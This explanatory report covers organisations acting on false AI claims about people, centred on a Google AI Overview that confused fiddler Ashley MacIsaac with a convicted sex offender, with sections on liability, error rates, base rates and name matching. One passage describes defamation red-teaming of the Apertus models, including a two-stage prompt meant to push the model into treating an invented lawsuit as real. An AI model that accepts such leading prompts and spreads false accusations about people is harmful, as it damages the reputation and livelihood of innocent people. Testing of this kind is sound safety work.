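# Acting on unverified AI claims about people and businesses: how to check them and who is responsible

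## How an AI statement about someone leads to a refusal

Employers, concert venues and purchasing departments look people up before dealing with them, and some of what they find now comes from AI systems, such as a paragraph at the top of a search page, a risk score, or an alert that a name or face resembles one on a list. An *AI claim* is any such statement, score or match about a person or a business. Some AI claims are false or are true only of somebody else. *Wrongful exclusion* happens when an organisation turns a person away because of such a claim, and the person can lose a job, a booking or an order as a result.

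What should an organisation check before it acts on an AI claim? And if it checks nothing, who should bear the loss: the person it turned away, the organisation, or the company whose system produced the claim? A case in Nova Scotia, Canada, raised both questions in December 2025, but it ended in July 2026 before any court had answered either.

### The MacIsaac case

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton who became famous in the 1990s with a double-platinum debut album. According to Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, he had offered to headline a concert on 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Before then, people in the community came across Google's AI Overview about him. An AI Overview is a new passage that Google's software writes in response to a search,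 using web pages that seem relevant. It often appears above the ordinary links.

The AI statement about Ashley MacIsaac falsely described him as a sex offender. According to his account in Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, it listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and placed him on the national sex offender registry. The convictions belonged to a man from Newfoundland with the same last name. MacIsaac's only reported criminal court case was for marijuana possession and ended in an absolute discharge in 2001.

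Community members complained, and the band council, which governs the First Nation, cancelled the concert. The account of the complaints comes from MacIsaac's later lawsuit, as summarised in the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* (Townsend, 2026) quotes the chief's message as MacIsaac repeated it to CTV News: "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions." MacIsaac had no idea what the chief was talking about. By his account, the chief told him the decision without asking whether the convictions were his.

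Much of this account comes only from MacIsaac, but the First Nation confirmed the central part. In a public apology quoted by Godin, it attributed its decisions to incorrect information from "an AI-assisted search", called the episode a case of mistaken identity, and regretted the harm to his reputation and livelihood. An organisation has little reason to admit such a mistake publicly unless it made one. MacIsaac accepted the apology and said he would play there when the time was right, but he did not want to go immediately because the false story had already spread widely online.

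Google gave a more general answer. Its Canadian spokesperson, Wendy Manton, said that AI Overviews change often, and that when the feature misreads web content, the company uses the example to improve its systems. Google also changed the search results for MacIsaac's name. It is less clear whether Google apologised to him. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reported that MacIsaac said it had. The longer version of that story on Global News leaves the apology out, Townsend wrote in January that there had been none, and MacIsaac's lawyers later pleaded that Google had never contacted him. The first report of an apology was probably a mistake.

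In February 2026, MacIsaac filed a statement of claim against Google, but not the First Nation, in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, seeking at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google had published the false statements itself and was also liable for their "foreseeable republication", which had led to the cancellation. He also argued that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that it could return untrue information, according to the lawsuit as quoted by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station. Part of the sum was for aggravated and punitive damages, on the ground that Google should not face a lighter penalty because the statements came from software it created and controls rather than from a human spokesperson.

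Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not yet filed a response when the press picked up the suit in May. A notice of discontinuance ended the action on 29 July. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported on 19 August that the notice contained no details and that neither side had answered questions. No later news of the suit has been published, and the reason it ended is not public. The case is a useful record of how a refusal happens, but it sets no precedent because no judge ruled on any of MacIsaac's arguments.

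The refusal was also unusually visible, because the chief told MacIsaac why the concert was cancelled. He has since wondered about a concert in Mexico that fell through earlier in 2025. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* reports that he has also wondered who else searched for him, read something similar and kept quiet. He has no evidence of either. When an organiser reads such a passage and never calls, the person has no chance to correct it. MacIsaac is famous enough that newspapers printed his side within days, and lawyers from around the world offered to help. He told the National Post that he was suing partly for people without a public profile.

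### The parties and the forms of an AI claim

MacIsaac was the *subject*, the person or business that the AI claim is about. Google was the *AI provider*, the company that builds or runs the system. The First Nation was the *acting institution*, the employer, venue or buyer that makes a decision based on the system's output. Many refusals also involve a *screening vendor*, which sells reports, scores or matches to acting institutions. The First Nation used only a free search page, but an employer that orders a background report usually has a vendor, which may run its own AI or rent someone else's. Each party can more easily assume that another has checked the claim when more parties are involved.

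People disagree about who is at fault in such an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316*, a public log entry on the MacIsaac case, lists Google as the alleged developer and deployer, and lists event organisers as well as the musician among those harmed. On that view, the council was also a victim of a bad product. But only the council decided to cancel, and it could have opened the articles behind the summary first. Both descriptions are accurate, so dividing the responsibility takes some thought.

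AI claims come in three forms, which can go wrong in different ways. One is a *written summary*, like the AI Overview, which a reader can check against other sources, for example by looking for a court record of the person's conviction. But the wording can change. The list of offences in MacIsaac's lawsuit differs slightly from the one he gave reporters in December, adding an assault causing bodily harm, and the National Post's account includes a sentence of twenty years on the registry. He may have remembered the summary differently, or different searches may have produced different text. Someone who checks a day later may not see the harmful passage, so an institution that intends to rely on a summary should at least save a copy.

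A score is harder to test. Suppose a vendor rates a supplier 82 out of 100 for risk of fraud. The supplier has no specific fact to deny. To challenge the score, someone has to find out what went into it, and the buyer that received it may not know.

The third form is a *match*. A system compares a name with a list, or a face at the door with stored photographs of banned visitors, and reports a likely hit. It can link the wrong person to an entry even when the entry itself is correct.

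The AI Overview's summary of MacIsaac included real convictions that belonged to a different MacIsaac, an error known as *conflation*. Gizmodo called it an apparent hallucination, the usual word for text that an AI system makes up, but the First Nation's phrase, "mistaken identity", fits better. The difference matters when checking the claim, because a council member who had searched for news of the crimes would have found it and felt surer than before, without establishing who committed them.

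### The legal ideas involved

Four legal concepts often come up in disputes over such refusals. The versions below are Canadian because the case is Canadian. Other common-law countries use the same concepts, but the details differ.

*Negligence* is carelessness that harms someone whom the careless party had a legal duty to protect. BCcampus's open textbook on business law describes this *duty of care* as a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to others. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's test, reproduced on UBC Wiki, the injured person must prove the duty, a breach of the standard of care, damage, and that the breach caused the damage both in fact and in law. Under model instructions for British Columbia juries from CLEBC (2025), a publisher of legal education, jurors compare the defendant with a person of ordinary prudence and intelligence, not a perfect one. If an institution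 acted on an alarming search result, the argument would therefore be about what a reasonably careful employer or concert organiser would have done with it. The institution might also argue that it owed the subject of the result no duty of care.

*Defamation* protects reputation, and a claimant needs to prove less. According to UBC Wiki, the words must tend to lower the claimant's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, refer to the claimant, and reach at least one other person. The last element is called *publication*, and a text message to one friend is enough. Once a claimant has proved these elements, courts presume that the words were false and did damage, and the defendant needs a defence. A Saskatchewan judgment quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for a defamation action?* describes defamation as a tort of strict liability, which means a defendant can be liable without having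 been careless.

If only MacIsaac read the chief's message, the chief did not legally publish it by sending it, however wrong it was. A neighbour who passed the AI Overview's contents on to the council did publish them, because repeating a defamatory statement (*republication*) can make the repeater liable too. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that a bare hyperlink to defamatory material is not publication. Howard Winkler, an experienced defamation lawyer with no part in the case, told the National Post that he found it hard to see how Google could rely on that ruling when it had written its own summary. His view is a prediction that this case will not test, because it was discontinued, though other defamation suits against AI providers may.

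Checking can, however, be a defence to defamation. The law firm Torys' *SCC creates defence of public interest responsible communication* (2009) describes two judgments from that year in which the Supreme Court of Canada protected people who publish false statements of fact on matters of public interest, provided they tried diligently to verify them. One of the judgments upheld a decision to set aside an award of $1.475 million against the Toronto Star. A newspaper that has telephoned everyone concerned can use this defence far more easily than someone who has forwarded a search result.

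*Breach of contract* means breaking a legally enforceable promise. If a venue has agreed to pay a performer for a given night and cancels because of a false AI claim, the performer can seek the money the agreement would have brought in, unless its terms allowed the cancellation. The venue is generally liable even if it believed the claim in good faith. But many subjects of false claims have no contract yet, so turning down a job applicant or would-be supplier breaks no promise. It is unclear whether MacIsaac had a contract, since an offer to headline a concert becomes one only if the other side accepts it and the two agree on definite terms.

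Several wrongdoers can share liability for one loss, and the rule for dividing it can determine how much the victim recovers. Suppose a musician loses $10,000 and a court puts 70 per cent of the blame on the AI provider and 30 per cent on the venue. If each pays only according to its *relative fault*, the provider owes $7,000 and the venue $3,000, and if the venue has gone bankrupt, the musician cannot collect the $3,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the musician can collect the whole $10,000 from either of them, and whichever pays must then try to recover the other's share. People harmed by false AI statements tend to prefer the second rule, but a large company with a small share of the blame has good reason to dislike it, because it may end up paying the others' shares as well.

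### When the warning is true

The council's decision is easy to criticize now that everyone knows the convictions for luring and for attempting to assault a minor were another man's. If they had been MacIsaac's, a council that dismissed the text as computer error and let him perform for local families would have failed people with at least as strong a claim on its care as any performer. If one of them had come to harm, a lawyer could have argued negligence with the same four elements, using the ignored warning as key evidence.

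An institution can wrongly exclude someone, which harms that person, or ignore a true warning, which harms the audience, staff or customers. An elected council hears first from its own members, who in this case had complained. The council also had little time, since MacIsaac learned of the problem in the same week the concert was due. Under that pressure, cancelling will usually feel like the safe choice, because most of the harm falls on an outsider.

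The seriousness of an accusation doesn't help an institution decide whether to act on it, because it makes it worse both to act on a false claim and to ignore a true one. Warning labels don't help much either. Many AI Overviews end with a warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but it applies equally to the true ones and the false ones, and MacIsaac complained that people who type in a name don't see it. It would help to have some idea of how often claims of this sort are wrong, and a check quick enough to finish before the institution has to decide. For the council, that check might have meant reading the articles behind the summary, which were about a man from Newfoundland.

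## How likely a damaging AI statement is to be wrong

No one seems to have published an error rate for damaging AI claims about named people. Researchers have measured how often AI search answers get factual questions wrong or cite pages that don't support them. Their figures for unsupported statements range from about 5% to over 40%. Even an exact error rate wouldn't be enough to determine whether a particular accusation is false, because the likelihood also depends on how many people have done what it alleges.

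### How the errors arise

An AI search feature finds pages related to the query, passes text from some of them to a language model, and displays the short answer the model writes, usually with links. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that about 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews, Google's version of this feature, did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

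Sometimes the page an AI answer links to is wrong. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a blog post in which Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, ranked himself first in a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google put him at the top of a list of tech journalists known for competitive eating. A malicious competitor could plant a false accusation in the same way, and anyone who followed the link would find the accusation there.

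Conflation, the error in the MacIsaac case, can happen when a search returns pages about several people or firms with the same name and the model writes about them as if they were one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed how models asked for a biography combine true facts about different people into a false life story. *AmbigDocs* (2024) gave models documents about different entities with the same name and described answers that merged them as arguably the most problematic kind. The models in both tests are long out of date, but the problem persists. Forrester (2026) was still warning search marketers about it in October in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

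A model can also state a conclusion that no page supports. Xu and colleagues cite an overview that described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said it would loop around without entering orbit. A similar error could turn a report that police questioned a company director into a statement that they charged her. In another case, Google's overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's list of inductees, which includes him. Associations from a model's training can also affect its conclusions. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), an audit of automated screening, found that prominent names can bias a model's judgement of a text. The audit used the names of public figures, but the same effect might harm an applicant who shares a notorious person's name.

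Some statements have no source. A language model produces likely-sounding text, and it can describe in detail a lawsuit that doesn't exist. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which general-purpose models gave invented or false material in 58% to 88% of answers about US federal court cases. AI legal research tools from two major publishers did so in more than 17% of queries. Giving a model documents to work from reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it.

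All of these errors appear in the same confident prose. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observed that obvious inventions are easy to catch, but people miss the errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. Readers see the differences only when they open the links.

| Error | What the reader sees | What the cited page contains |
|---|---|---|
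| Bad source page | A claim with a working link | The same false claim |
| Conflation | Specific facts, often with several links | True facts about somebody else |
| Unsupported conclusion | A firm statement with a relevant link | The right person, but a weaker or contrary statement |
| Invention | A fluent statement, with or without a link | Nothing on the point |

### Measured error rates

The most quoted figure is that Google's AI Overviews are right about nine times in ten. It comes from a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026. The Star reports that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

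*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, reports a smaller sample for the later figure. Oumi could fully assess 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews, because it kept only those whose links led to exact passages it could find. About 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. Of the 4,876 claims in those overviews, 67% were supported. The newspaper also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb gives the same two percentages for a comparison of just 158 questions, so the rise is less certain than the newspaper's figures suggest.

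Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb responded to the first objection by saying that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because an employer who searches for a name will read the whole passage. Oumi graded only the fact each question asked for and didn't check the other statements in each overview.

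The results may also be out of date, since Google changes AI Overviews often and the second round took place in February.

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 real searches from Google's public list of trending queries and received 7,583 AI overviews. They split the text into 98,020 single claims and used another AI model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims to be unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. But the researchers hadn't collected text from social media sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

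Half of those queries were about sport, so the 11% may not apply to searches for a job applicant. In the same study, queries of two words, the length of many names, produced an overview only 3.4% of the time, while questions beginning with "who" produced one 47.9% of the time. Two people looking up the same supplier or performer may therefore see quite different pages, depending on how they phrase the search.

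Results were much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google on 16–18 September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4%. Oumi's publicly available checking software rated 47.1% of the statements it could test as supported by the cited pages. The software was stricter than human readers, and correcting for that raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

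The gap between 11% unsupported and roughly 43% doesn't mean that Google's product became four times worse over the summer, because the health questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated situations, and the two teams used different checking models. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that the scores had no relationship to how well the cited pages supported the text. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. If that holds outside medicine, the presence or absence of links is poor evidence of whether an accusation is true.

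News may be closer to the material that accusations come from. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about current affairs. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Many of those problems concerned sourcing. The EBU's press release (2025) says 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. It also reports some improvement on an earlier BBC study, and the companies have since released newer models.

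### Tests on people and firms

Very few tests ask about named individuals and check the answers by hand. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) did so for scholars, chosen because there is a lot of reliable public information about them. Qwen3 Coder, one of the models tested, refused almost every request when it had no search tool. When it had one, it stopped refusing, but only 8.2% of the facts it gave were correct. Current models would probably do much better, but there is far less information online about most job applicants than about these scholars.

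The developers of Apertus, a family of open models built mainly by Swiss universities, tested for defamation of private people before releasing version 1.5. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests, run in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. In one, the testers used a two-stage prompt to lead the model towards a lawsuit that didn't exist and see whether it would treat the lawsuit as real. In the other, they looked for biographies that had enough correct detail to identify a private person but also included false details about that person's life.

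The models refused to write the biography in the great majority of cases. When they did write one, they usually added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. They rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian, which the team had included as a language with relatively little training data. The report gives no rates for these tests or number of names tested, and results varied a good deal between names and languages. The models may also have done well partly because they tend to refuse requests in general. Over the later stages of training, the smaller model's refusal rate on a set of borderline prompts rose from under 4% to about 82%. An institution acting on AI claims would be unwise to expect a search feature designed to answer questions to refuse as often.

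Evidence about firms comes mostly from companies that sell services in this area. *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Empirank checked 182 businesses recommended by OpenAI's system and found 24 incorrect claims, which affected one business in nine. Empirank could not confirm another 479 claims. The audit counts a wrong opening time the same as a false fraud allegation, so most of these errors may be harmless to the firm. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) is a press release launching a brand-protection service. The company benefits from reporting a high number, but this kind of error is plausible for businesses with similar names. False claims about firms can be serious. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI overview stating that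 the state's attorney general was suing the company.

### Why a flag can be wrong half the time

Suppose an employer uses a tool to check 10,000 applicants for fraud convictions. Suppose also that 1% of the applicants have one (the *base rate*), that the tool flags 95% of those people (its *sensitivity*), and that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its *false-positive rate*).

Of the 10,000 applicants, 100 have a conviction, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 who have none, so 95 of its 194 flags, or 49%, are correct. The tool still classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its seller could honestly advertise 99% accuracy.

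*Bayes' rule* is the general version of this sum. In words, the chance that a flagged person has the damaging fact equals the true flags divided by all the flags. In symbols, write D for having the fact, F for a flag, b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

P(D | F) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With the employer's numbers, that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or 0.49.

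How often a tool's flags are right depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of applicants had a fraud conviction, the same tool's flags would be right 91% of the time, but if only one in a thousand had one, they would be right about 9% of the time. Serious accusations usually concern rare conduct, so they are more likely to be false than accusations of something common, unless the tool also makes fewer mistakes about them. Face matching at a venue's door has the same problem, since hardly anyone who walks in is on the banned list.

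Better sensitivity barely helps here. A tool that caught all 100 convictions would still be right only 50% of the time when it flagged someone. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise that figure to 66%. An employer choosing between screening vendors should ask for the false-positive rate and what sort of people the vendor measured it on. Oumi's 91% is the share of trivia questions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often a system accuses someone who has done nothing.

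A false-positive rate is also an average over everyone checked, and errors from shared names don't fall evenly. Someone who has the same name as a convicted fraudster may face the same false flag at one employer after another, while someone with an unusual name may never face one. A flag against the first applicant could therefore be much more likely to be wrong than the 49% figure suggests, and a flag against the second less likely.

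The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that the person has a fraud conviction from 1% before the search to 49%. That amply justifies looking further, but it is a weak reason for the employer to reject the person.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the employer puts the 194 flagged applicants through a second check, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose too that this check is *independent*, meaning a mistake by the first tool doesn't make the second more likely to err about the same person. The second check confirms about 90 of the 95 true flags and about 5 of the 99 false ones, so a flag it confirms is right about 95% of the time.

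The first tool missed 5 of the 100 convictions, and after both checks the employer has missed about 10. A school hiring a caretaker might not accept that and might prefer to have a person review every case on which the two checks disagree.

The gain from using a second tool depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first tool's. If the second tool repeats 80% of the first one's false flags, about 79 of the 99 remain, and a flag raised by both tools is right only 53% of the time.

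| Checks | True flags left | False flags left | Convictions missed | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First tool only | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% |
| Independent second check | 90 | 5 | 10 | 95% |
| Second tool repeats half the false flags | 90 | 50 | 10 | 65% |
| Second tool repeats 80% of them | 90 | 79 | 10 | 53% |

At 80%, the employer has paid for two checks, lost five more true cases and gained four percentage points. The employer may also feel much more confident, which is probably worse than not checking.

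Asking another chatbot can easily be a check of this kind. Two chatbots may find the same web pages, and much of their training text is the same. If a news report gives only a name and a town, both have to guess which person it means. Nobody has measured how often chatbots share errors about damaging claims, so the 80% is only an assumption. A small test on author records shows how a shared error can happen. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, whether 372 pairs of records with matching surnames and first initials belonged to the same researcher. Both answered yes with high confidence for only seven pairs, and one of those was wrong. Both models matched Jeongheon Kim with Jaeik Kim because the two had coauthors in common, although their given names were plainly different. Models from different companies might have shared fewer errors.

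Asking the same system again is an even weaker check. The Star notes that Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. If an accusation disappears on the second try, the employer knows that the output is unstable, but not which version is true.

Checking with another chatbot is more useful for catching pure invention, because two systems are unlikely to make up the same lawsuit independently. Asking whether a supplier was sued for fraud in 2023 gives the second system most of the claim, so its agreement does not confirm anything. An open question about the supplier's legal history is a better test.

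When two people share a name, no model can tell them apart from the name alone, so giving a model more information about them helps more than asking more models. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical figures from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with identical names. Given only the names, every model got all five pairs wrong, so consulting several models would not have helped. Given further evidence about the people, one model told four of the pairs apart and declined to decide on the fifth, though five pairs is a very small sample.

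## Tracing the claim to its source and confirming identity

An institution that comes across a damaging AI claim has to trace it to an official record to find out whether the event happened, then compare the details in that record with what it knows about the subject to find out whether the subject was the person involved. The convictions in the MacIsaac summary were real, so only the comparison would have exposed the mistake.

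### From the summary to the record

The first step is to save the output, because the subject may later want to know exactly what the institution read. A useful copy includes the full answer with its links, the wording of the query, the date and time, and the name of the product.

Whoever is checking the claim should then open every page the answer cites and save those too. They should check whether the claim appears on the page in equally strong terms, since police questioning, a charge and a conviction are different events. They should also check whom the page is about. A news report may include an age, a town, a middle name or a photograph. It's best to write these details down before looking at the subject's file, since a reader who has already decided that the person is guilty will tend to skip the detail that doesn't fit. The checker should also note when the events happened and when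 someone last updated the page, because an article from the day of an arrest can't include an acquittal a year later.

Five pages that repeat one news agency story count as one source. The reader should trace the claim back to a page where the writer explains how they know it, and then look for the *authoritative record*, the document kept by the body that made the decision. This is the court file for a conviction or lawsuit, the regulator's notice for a ban or fine, and the official register for a licence, directorship or insolvency. These records usually show how the matter ended, and they often identify the person more precisely than a newspaper does.

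If no such record turns up, the institution should treat the claim as unproved. The claim may still be true, because the search may have covered the wrong court or the wrong spelling. A failed search counts more heavily against a claim if the alleged event would have left a record. If a woman was convicted of fraud in 2019, there should be a court record, so a careful search that finds none is a good reason to suspect that the claim was made up. If the claim is that former colleagues accused her of bullying, there may never have been an official record. The best available source is then whoever first made the accusation, since a newspaper's report of it proves only that somebody made it.

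Some records are closed to the public. Courts seal files, cases involving children are usually confidential, and the public can't search Canada's national sex offender registry, where the AI Overview said MacIsaac was listed. The same fact can often be confirmed another way. A conviction that puts someone on a closed registry normally comes from a case heard in open court, so the court office may be able to confirm it. Otherwise the institution can, where the law allows, ask the subject for an official certificate or for consent to an official check. Some places forbid employers to ask about sealed convictions, so employers there have to stop the inquiry.

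A claim that the institution can't confirm by any of these routes stays unproved. A file being closed is no evidence against the subject, because outsiders can't tell whether the subject's name is in it. The AI system normally can't see the file either, so if a summary describes an entry in a closed register and none of its cited pages mentions that entry, the institution has good reason to doubt the summary.

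### Why a name is not enough

*Name-only matching* means attaching a record to a person only because the first and last names are the same or similar. In an advisory opinion on the practice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021), a US regulator, pointed out that the 2010 US census counted more than 2.4 million people called Smith and more than a million with each of ten other surnames.

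Suppose 400 people share a full name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years. About 7 of them would have been born in any given year (400 / 60). Sixty years contain about 21,900 days, so the expected number born on any given date is 400 / 21,900, or about 0.02.

Suppose one of the 400 has a fraud conviction, and an employer has an applicant with that name. If all 400 were equally likely to apply, the chance that the applicant is the convicted person is 1 in 400. A matching birth year raises it to about 1 in 7. A matching full date of birth raises it to about 99%, because it is very unlikely that anyone else among the 400 was born on that date.

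News reports tend to give an age instead of a date of birth. An age only narrows the date of birth to a twelve-month period, as a birth year does, so about 7 of the 400 would fit the article. Some court records also show only the birth year. An institution that finds an article about a 41-year-old with the right name therefore still has reason to look for the full date of birth or another detail, such as a middle name or former address.

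Even a full date of birth isn't enough to confirm identity for the most common names. The CFPB cites a study that found more than 30,000 Americans for each of several name combinations, such as James Smith. If 30,000 people's births were spread evenly over 60 years, there would be 500 people for each birth year and about 1.4 for each date of birth. So if an applicant called James Smith has the same date of birth as a convicted James Smith, the record is nearly as likely to belong to somebody else as to the applicant. One US appeals court thought there could be over 125,000 David Smiths, which would mean almost six for each date of birth.

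Births aren't spread evenly, because names go in and out of fashion. If half of the 400 were born in a single decade, the expected number for a date in that decade would be about 0.05, still small. But a screening vendor that checks people by the thousand will regularly run into rare coincidences. The 400 people form 79,800 possible pairs, and on average three or four of those pairs share a full date of birth.

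A matching address is weaker evidence than it seems, since a father and son with the same name may live together for years. A middle name is more useful when both the record and the applicant's form include it. One clear contradiction should outweigh several vague similarities. If the birth year in the record is 20 years from the applicant's, the institution should assume the record belongs to someone else unless it can show that the date is wrong.

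A name search can also miss the right person's record. Someone who has married, divorced or changed gender may have a record under a former name, which a search for the current name will miss. Names written in another script can have several correct spellings in English. A tool that accepts similar spellings finds more of these records, but it also flags more innocent people. Registration numbers help distinguish firms, as dates of birth help distinguish people, because two companies with almost the same name will have different numbers on the same official register.

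Errors from name-only matching probably affect some groups more than others. Census data cited by the CFPB show that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population of the United States, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. About 16.3% of Hispanic respondents had one of their group's ten most common surnames, compared with 4.5% of non-Hispanic white respondents. The pattern was similar for Asian and Black respondents, and the bureau inferred that name-only matching is riskier for all three groups. The figures measure how concentrated surnames are, not how often mismatches occur, but they strongly support that inference. An employer that rejects people because of a name match may turn away more innocent Hispanic applicants than white ones, even if it never considers ethnicity.

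### The car buyer on the terrorist list

The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) began when a business accepted a name-only match without question. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and it is generally illegal to do business with anyone on it. In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, began selling an add-on to its credit reports that compared customers' names with the list.

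The software compared only first and last names, according to the appeals court's opinion, which is reprinted in TransUnion's petition to the Supreme Court (TransUnion, 2020). For other damaging records, such as tax liens, TransUnion required at least one more identifier.

Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, sued TransUnion in 2005 after it sold a car dealership a report that matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in actual damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to revamp its practices. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2010. TransUnion then began to require first and last names to match exactly and to call the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

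On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. The couple had picked a Maxima and agreed on a price when the dealership ran a credit check. The report on Ramirez carried an alert that his name matched one in the OFAC database. A salesman told him that Nissan wouldn't sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez later cancelled a family trip to Mexico.

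The dealership already had the evidence that cleared Ramirez. The appeals court found that the same report listed the two men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. It gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and his middle initial as L, which fitted neither of them. The salesman could have compared the dates in a few seconds, but he refused to check any further. In a letter to Ramirez a few days later, TransUnion said that financial institutions have to verify whether a potential match is the person on the list, and that they may ask for a date of birth or an identity document.

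Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of all 8,185 people to whom it had sent a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011. The jury found that the company had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on the accuracy and use of such reports. It awarded each class member about $7,337, or more than $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court decided which members of the class had suffered a harm concrete enough for a federal court to compensate, not whether name-only matching is lawful. It held by five votes to four that 1,853 of them had, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during those months. The other 6,332 had not, because the two sides had agreed that no potential creditor received the same kind of alert in their files in that period. Justice Kavanaugh compared such a file to a defamatory letter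 left in its writer's desk drawer.

TransUnion argued that even the 1,853 were unharmed, since calling someone a "potential match" was misleading but not literally false. The Court rejected this because it thought the harm of being labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to the harm of being labelled a terrorist. A vendor can't count on cautious wording to make a bad match harmless, as the Nissan salesman's reaction to the alert shows.

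Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that TransUnion owed a duty of accuracy to each person individually, so breaching it was enough to let that person sue. The class had also argued that many of the 6,332 reports probably reached businesses at some other time during the 46 months the claim covered, because people usually request their own reports when they are about to apply for something. The majority called this a serious argument but found the inference too weak without evidence about particular people. Someone who never learns why a lender or landlord turned them down would struggle to collect that evidence.

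The litigation ended with a $9 million settlement fund for 1,939 people, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022). The estimated payment was more than $2,200 per person.

### The US guidance and whether it still stands

The CFPB published its opinion on name-only matching less than five months after the Supreme Court's decision. It concluded that the practice breaks a reporting agency's legal duty to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and that agencies may often need several identifiers besides the name. If an agency's source has only names, the agency must take further steps, such as consulting a more detailed source. The opinion covered companies that sell *consumer reports*, which are used for decisions about people, such as lending and hiring. It didn't apply to a venue that reads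 a free search page, but the advice suits a venue just as well.

The opinion describes several earlier cases that regulators settled. In 2014 a background screening company settled allegations that it had used name-only matches to tell employers whether job applicants were on a sex offender registry. In 2019 the bureau settled with another company that had matched criminal records by name plus either a date of birth or an address. The bureau objected that people with common names may also share a date of birth or an address, as the James Smith figures suggest.

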